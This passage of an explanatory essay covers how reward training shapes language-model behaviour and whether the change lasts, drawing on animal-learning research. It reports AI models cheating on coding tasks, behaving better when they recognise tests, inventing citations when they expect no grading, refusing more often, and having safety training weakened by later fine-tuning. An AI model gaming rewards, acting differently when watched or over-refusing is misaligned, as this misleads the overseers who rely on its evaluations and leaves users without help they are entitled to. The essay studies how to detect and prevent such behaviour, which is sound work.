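| All 12 domains, with reward for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

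In the main comparison, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model trained on health conversations did better even at programming. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacks, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. This model also had one significant decline.

The helpfulness variant is the most informative control. It was trained on the same conversations as the main model, but its grader rewarded being helpful and following instructions instead of the traits. The main model improved significantly on 7 of the 10 evaluations where the helpfulness variant showed no significant gain. The reward must therefore have contributed to these gains, since training on conversations about honesty and risk was not enough to produce them.

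Some of the gains came from refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests and the baseline 13.2 percent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the requests that both models answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average, but seven of the 20 evaluations measured the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.061. The gain on the scheming test was only 0.002, so refusals probably account for most of the improvement on that test.

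The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain across those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. This gap doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it noticed the tests, since the evaluations differ in many other ways, but I expect ordinary users to see a gain closer to 3.6 points.

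Training the model for good conduct didn't reduce its ability. The trait-trained model scored 76.2 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for the baseline, and 30.5 percent on real software tasks, compared with 23.4 percent. A monitor reading its reasoning could also detect misconduct at least as well as before.

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to undo the good conduct by prompting each model to act as a bad medical adviser, then measured its average score on five health and mental health evaluations. The baseline model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to be a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

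After being trained to give bad medical advice, a model with no reward training lost 0.35 points on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and the trait-trained model lost 0.31. On a general test of misalignment, the losses were 0.36 and 0.08. Training on bad advice thus made the trait-trained model worse at answering medical questions but not much more misaligned in general.

The comparison in this last experiment is weaker than the others, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out. They used a model from before reward training instead of the baseline with the same amount of ordinary reward training, and any long course of reward training might make a model harder to corrupt. Khursheed and colleagues wrongly describe the comparison model as compute-matched, which gives the result more weight than it deserves. The study's error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated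 training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI trained the models again.

### A test plan for the citation model

The trainer should first list rules that would have earned a high score in training, then find requests for which those rules lead to different behaviour. The table shows what the model would do under four such rules when no real source exists. Each row after the first changes one thing about the training requests.

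| Request | Admits if it can't verify | Admits if no extract is attached | Admits on medical subjects | Admits if it expects grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Irrelevant extract attached | Admits | Invents | Admits | Admits |
| History instead of medicine | Admits | Admits | Invents | Admits |
| No sign of grading | Admits | Admits | Admits | Invents |

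The trainer also needs to test requests for which real sources exist. A model that has learned to admit ignorance whenever it isn't given an extract will say it doesn't know a famous paper that it could have cited correctly.

Some new subjects should be far from medicine, such as case law, local history and football. New formats could include a reference list, a footnote in a long essay, a comment in a program and a request in French. The trainer should also test combinations of these features, because some rules may depend on more than one. Five subjects, four formats and two grading conditions make 40 combinations. At 300 requests each, they produce 12,000 answers. The regular grader can score them all while the librarian checks a sample from every combination.

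If the model invents 3 citations in 300, its true rate of invented citations for that combination is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. The trainer should look at each combination separately, because a model that is honest 99 percent of the time in 39 of 40 combinations and always invents sources in the last still averages 96.5 percent.

To test whether the model behaves differently when it is graded, a trainer can present the same request once with a note that a program will score the answer and once as an ordinary user message. Removing the note may not be enough, because the model could still recognise a test from its style. Requests from real users, used with permission and without private details, are harder to recognise as tests. A trainer with more resources could use the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of the model, one on documents saying that graders reward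 admissions and the other on documents saying that they reward confident citations. If only one copy stays honest, the model's honesty depends on what it has learned about what graders reward.

Some tests should leave the model no acceptable way to finish. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had missed the severe misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. For the citation model, the equivalent could be an online form that requires a reference for a claim that has none. An honest model would leave the form unsubmitted and explain why.

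Related traits need separate tests, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee good results on the others. The trainer could check whether the model invents quotations, statistics or court cases, whether it claims to have run code that it never ran, and whether it withdraws a mistake when a user questions it. Across 13 OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations, and even two tests of reward hacking weren't strongly correlated. The trainer should also count refusals in everyday conversations, in case the model has learned to be overcautious.

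These results mean little without comparison models. One comparison model should get the same amount of training without the citation requests, to show what would have changed anyway. Another should train on the citation requests with a reward for general helpfulness, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the requests. If possible, the trainer should repeat each run, because Jose and Stastny's results varied a lot between runs with the same settings.

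If the model fails when an irrelevant extract is attached, the trainer can add such requests to the training set, much as moving the coin in some levels taught programs to look for it. Those requests then no longer test what the model learned beyond its training cases. The trainer should keep other misleading attachments out of training, such as a bibliography on the wrong subject or a catalogue page full of retracted papers, and use them to check whether the model has learned to verify sources or only to distrust extracts.

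## Testing whether the change lasts

Suppose the citation model has passed every test so far and admits the problem 99 times in 100. The trainer might now stop the rewards, users might meet the model in a setting the trainer never used, or somebody might train it on something else. Each of these needs its own test, because a behaviour can survive one and not another. (Instinctive drift is a separate problem, since the trained behaviour gives way while the reward continues.)

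### Extinction and spontaneous recovery

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops, a decline called extinction. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) rewarded six rats with condensed milk until they pressed between 3 and 20 times a minute. By the sixth session without milk, most pressed less than once every two minutes.

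The rats may not have unlearned the response, because an extinguished response can come back without further reward. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which students clicked a mouse to shoot at enemy vehicles. They clicked more than 100 times a minute while clicking destroyed vehicles, and fewer than 20 after it stopped working. When they returned 48 hours later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although clicking still did nothing. Pavlov had seen the same effect, called spontaneous recovery, in dogs.

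The review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021) concludes that extinction depends on new learning that inhibits the response, and that it does not substantially erase the original learning. A low response rate at the end of an extinction session is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has gone, so the trainer has to measure again a few days later.

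### Resurgence

Trainers often reward an alternative while they extinguish an unwanted behaviour. In the citation problem, the unwanted behaviour is inventing a citation and the alternative is admitting to not having one. The danger is resurgence, in which the unwanted behaviour returns when the alternative is no longer rewarded.

In *Mechanisms of resurgence of an extinguished instrumental behavior*, Winterbauer and Bouton (2010) gave rats food for pressing one lever, then only for pressing a second lever, then for neither. When neither lever produced food, the rats started pressing the first one again. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults pressed an on-screen button more than 100 times a minute for points worth money. Their rate fell to zero when only a second button earned points. When that button stopped earning points too, they pressed the first one about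 40 times a minute.

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues combined resurgence with spontaneous recovery. Their 80 students defended a coast in a computer game, first with one key and then with another. One group had a 48-hour break before the test, one found that the second key no longer worked, one had both changes and one had neither. Averaged over the four test trials, use of the first key rose in every group except the group with neither change, and it rose most in the group with both.

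A test that ended after the first trial would have missed the resurgence, apparently because students needed that trial to discover that the second key had stopped working. A test for relapse therefore has to last long enough for the learner to notice the change.

Resurgence matters in clinics, where therapists teach children to ask for what they want instead of hurting themselves or others. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* explains that children may ask so often that carers can't always provide it. Therapists then reward the requests less often, and the old behaviour may return. According to *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, applied research has found resurgence after up to 76 percent of such reductions.

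Practice with unrewarded periods can help the change last. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, cite earlier work in which sessions with reward for the alternative behaviour alternated with equally long sessions without it. This reduced later resurgence of the old behaviour, plausibly because the end of the reward no longer came as a surprise.

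### Why occasional reward lasts longer

Animals rewarded only some of the time usually keep responding for longer after the reward stops than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

One explanation is that occasional reward makes it harder to detect that reward has stopped. A rat that gets food for every press has evidence of the change after one unrewarded press. If food follows a random 10 percent of presses, the chance of 20 unrewarded presses in a row is 12 percent (0.9²⁰) even while food is still available. The chance drops below 5 percent only at 29 in a row.

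Difficulty noticing that reward has stopped can't fully explain why animals keep responding after occasional reward. In separate experiments in 1962, Jenkins and Theios gave animals occasional reward, then constant reward, then none. The animals still persisted, although the change should have been easy to notice. Capaldi's explanation fits this result better. An animal on occasional reward often fails, tries again and gets food, so it learns to respond after failure. During extinction every response fails, and the animal has learned to treat failure as a cue to continue. Amsel gave a similar account in terms of frustration.

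Animal trainers reward every correct response at first and then gradually reward fewer, because less frequent reward makes the new behaviour more persistent. Clinical results show that reducing the reward too quickly can bring back the old behaviour.

### Rewarding what people already enjoy

Some psychologists claim that rewarding a behaviour can leave it weaker than it would have been without the reward. In 1973 Lepper, Greene and Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, with no reward on offer, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing, compared with 18 percent for the surprised children and 17 percent for those who had received nothing.

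The researchers called this overjustification. A child who draws to get a certificate may come to see drawing as a way to get certificates. The children who got the same certificate as a surprise kept drawing, so the promise seems to have caused the loss of interest.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. People who expected a tangible reward for an interesting activity later chose to do it less, by about 0.36 standard deviations on average. Praise increased how much they chose to do it by about 0.33. Cameron and Pierce had concluded from their own meta-analysis in 1994 that the harm was limited and easy to avoid, and they defended this view with Banko in 2001. They found that rewards increased later interest in dull tasks, but reduced it in interesting tasks when the rewards were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance.

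Both sides accept something like the result with the pens. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing well, which Deci and colleagues found harmful and Cameron and colleagues found neutral or helpful. On either account, the risk is greatest when a trainer rewards people for something they would have done anyway, and much smaller when they rarely do it by default.

### What happens to a model without rewards

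A language model gets no rewards in ordinary use, but this doesn't change its behaviour. Its weights change only when somebody runs an update, so its possible answers to a given request have the same probabilities two days or two years later. Once the weights are fixed, how often it was rewarded in training makes no further difference. Even if training continues and every answer scores 0, GRPO learns nothing because the scores are all equal.

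A KL penalty can reverse the change once the reward for it stops. Suppose the trainer moves on to rewarding arithmetic and leaves the citation requests in the training mixture without scoring them. The penalty still compares the model with the original starting model. Admissions are now 99 times as likely as they were, so at a β of 0.1 each one scores −0.1 × log 99, or −0.46. Inventions are 1/99 as likely as they were, so each one scores +0.46. Training then makes inventions more likely until the model is back near 1 admission in 100. The trainer can prevent this by making the honest model the new reference, so that the penalty keeps the model close to its honest behaviour.

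### Renewal in a different setting

Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, tested whether extinction carries over from one place to another. They used two sets of boxes that differed in smell, floor and wall pattern:

1. For five days, 32 rats pressed a lever in one box for food that became available about every 30 seconds.
2. For four days, pressing earned nothing. Half the rats stayed in the training box and half moved to the other one.
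3. Each rat then had a 10-minute test in both boxes, still without food.

The rats that had moved to a different box for extinction pressed more than ten times as much back in the training box as in the extinction box. The rats that had stayed in the training box for extinction pressed 67.2 percent more in the other box, although they had never earned food by pressing there. This return of an extinguished response in a different setting is called renewal, and all 32 rats showed it.

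In a second experiment, rats given 12 extinction sessions pressed less overall than rats given 4, but changing the box still increased their pressing. The trained response was also sensitive to its setting, since rats that moved to a new box for extinction pressed less there than rats that stayed in the original one.

When Benavides and colleagues returned their six rats to the training box, five pressed more in the first session, but only at 5 to 25 percent of their rewarded rate. This recovery faded after two sessions. In most rats, the distribution of presses across five levers also became more like the trained pattern.

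An extinguished behaviour doesn't always return when an animal leaves the setting where it was extinguished. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats learned to go to a food or drink port at a signal, and the experimenters then extinguished this response in the same box. When tested in a different box, the rats went to the port less than they did in the original one.

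A language model's setting includes its instructions, its tools and how the operator samples its answers. Operators can vary the model's choices more or less by adjusting a number called temperature, which leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose one token decides between admitting ignorance and inventing an answer, and the odds favour admitting ignorance by 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and the share of invented answers rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. A trainer who tested only at a temperature of 1 would miss this increase.

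### Children who leave their parents' rewards behind

When people grow up, both their setting and the source of their rewards change. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes considers how this affects parental training. He argues from existing evidence rather than from an experiment.

Byrnes holds that people learn their goals and habits through reinforcement during their lives, but that an innate system in the brain supplies the reward. A child learns whatever that system favours when parents are around. As an adult, the child changes jobs, moves house and meets new people, and so tries other ways of behaving. The ones that feel rewarding last, and the parents' training fades. Because innate reward systems differ partly for genetic reasons, adult personality would be heritable even though people learn it.

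Byrnes adds that parents never controlled much of the reward. They can't see a child's thoughts, so they may praise a child who is secretly defiant, and the child may not enjoy the praise. He imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding 3,000 times a day but gets praise only a few times. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

The argument relies on heritability studies in which the effects of parenting fade by adulthood, rapid cultural changes such as the acceptance of gay marriage in the United States, and people who behave differently with family than with friends. Byrnes discusses the twin and adoption studies further in *Heritability*. He excludes abuse and neglect, and accepts that some things last, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

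The evidence that people continue to learn is stronger than the evidence that innate reward decides which learned behaviours they keep. Cultural change shows that adults can drop old attitudes, but rewards from friends and employers could also explain this. Twin studies attribute roughly half the variation in personality to genes, but they don't show how genes produce it. A commenter on the essay makes another good objection, that there are so many possible ways of living that early experience may determine which ones a person ever tries, and a lifetime may be too short to find the rest.

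If Byrnes is right, a trainer who controls only part of a learner's reward should expect the change in behaviour to fade when that control ends. A language model with fixed weights, however, has no innate reward that keeps training it.

### The elasticity of language models

New training can undo the old. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return towards what they learned in pretraining, the long first stage of text prediction. Their theoretical argument treats a model as a program that compresses text:

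1. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. A text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Better prediction therefore means better compression.
2. A model has limited capacity, so it can't capture every detail of its training data.
3. If it compresses several datasets with one code, the larger ones have more influence on that code.
4. Adding a small new dataset worsens the fit to the old ones. Under the paper's assumptions, each fit worsens in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

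As a formula, with |D| for the size of a dataset and Δ for the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset,

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a change of 0.0001 nats in the fit to the first goes with a change of about 1 nat in the fit to the second. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

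The theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another. It also assumes that the text follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. Because these assumptions are generous, the experiments are more important than the proof.

The "resistance" experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back than forward. Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models on each of three sets of example answers, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. These are the training losses for Llama 2 7B with the first and last copies, where a lower loss means the model fitted the answers better.

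| Example answers | Last copy trained back towards the first | First copy trained forward towards the last |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (following instructions) | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.285 | 0.288 |

Training a model back towards an earlier copy gave a lower loss than training in the other direction in all 27 of the study's comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions use different answers as targets. If earlier copies write simpler answers, those would be easier to fit whether or not the model tends to return to its earlier behaviour.

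The "rebound" experiment is more relevant to relapse. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, or as many safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

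Training on bad examples should make any model worse, but models that had first received more good training unexpectedly ended up with a worse final result. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). When the researchers trained models on negative reviews first, later training on positive reviews undid the earlier training in the same way, so elasticity is not a preference for bad behaviour.

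### Whether elasticity applies to reward training

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. In another test, Ji and colleagues used DPO for the second stage and saw the same pattern with film reviews. But DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, and the first stage still used examples. None of their models learned the good behaviour from outcome rewards on its own attempts.

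The general vulnerability carries over to reward training, because later updates can change any weights, however they were trained. The size of the effect may differ, since the compression argument depends on the size of the safety dataset and reward training has no fixed set of target answers to count. Reward training also tends to change a model less, and these experiments don't show whether a smaller change is harder or easier to reverse. The OpenAI model that was rewarded for good conduct resisted harmful training fairly well on a general test of misalignment, which suggests that rebound isn't inevitable.

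### Harmless data that weakens safety

Later work has studied which kinds of further training weaken safety training. Hsiung and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training held up less well when its data closely resembled the data used afterwards. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers and calculated each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the weights. They then trained safety-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

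| Examples used | Successful attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, Llama | Llama's KL from its pretrained version | Llama's KL from its safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% | – | 0 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks in every case. The examples with the largest gradients weakened safety the most and left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. Many of these examples had very short answers, for instance to classification questions, where the safety-trained model would have written much more. A mismatch in format can therefore weaken safety even when the subject is harmless.

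Choosing examples with middling gradients also helped when Bach and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row. Attacks then succeeded 6.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent after ordinary training. Examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy, because the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights only slightly, and only in the last layer. This study, too, trained the model on examples rather than with reward.

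### Two kinds of relapse

The rats and students went back to an old response after a break, a change of box or the loss of another reward. Nobody had retrained them on that response, so they must have kept the old learning throughout. A language model relapses because later updates change its weights, and the relapse stops when the updates stop. If somebody stops training the citation model when it is back at 50 percent honesty, it stays there.

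Rebound suggests that the old behaviour remains easy to recover from the weights, so training may not fully erase it in models either. But the old behaviour won't return over time if the weights stay fixed. If such a model invents sources in an unfamiliar setting, it would have done the same there on the day training ended, and a wider test could have found the problem then.

### Checks and maintenance

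An animal trainer should test the behaviour again after several days, in a different place, and during a period without reward. Training in several places from the start also makes sense.

The citation model needs a test after every update and every change to its instructions, tools or sampling, but not just because time has passed. The trainer can use the same 300 requests for unverifiable sources each time. A model that is honest 99 percent of the time should invent about 3 citations. An alarm set at 8 or more would go off falsely in about 1 percent of tests. If the rate of invented citations rose to 5 percent, the alarm would catch it about 98 percent of the time.

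The trainer can test how durable the honesty is by trying to train it away in copies of the model. One copy could train on 100, 500 and then 2,000 ordinary examples with short answers, and another on the same numbers of examples with confident, invented citations. The trainer records how many examples it takes to bring each copy's honesty below 90 percent. Running the same test on a model that learned honesty from written examples would help show whether honesty learned through reward lasts longer, which Ji and colleagues didn't test.

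To keep the model honest, the trainer can include scored citation requests in all later reward training. This needs little attention because the strength of the correction adjusts automatically. While the model is honest 99 percent of the time, most groups of answers contain no invented citations and so cause no change. If honesty slips, more groups contain an invented citation, and the correction gets stronger. When later training uses examples instead of rewards, the trainer can leave out the examples with the largest gradients.

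Maintenance works only while the trainer controls the updates. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model without the citation requests. In that case, the test on the copies is the best available guide to how long the model's honesty would last.
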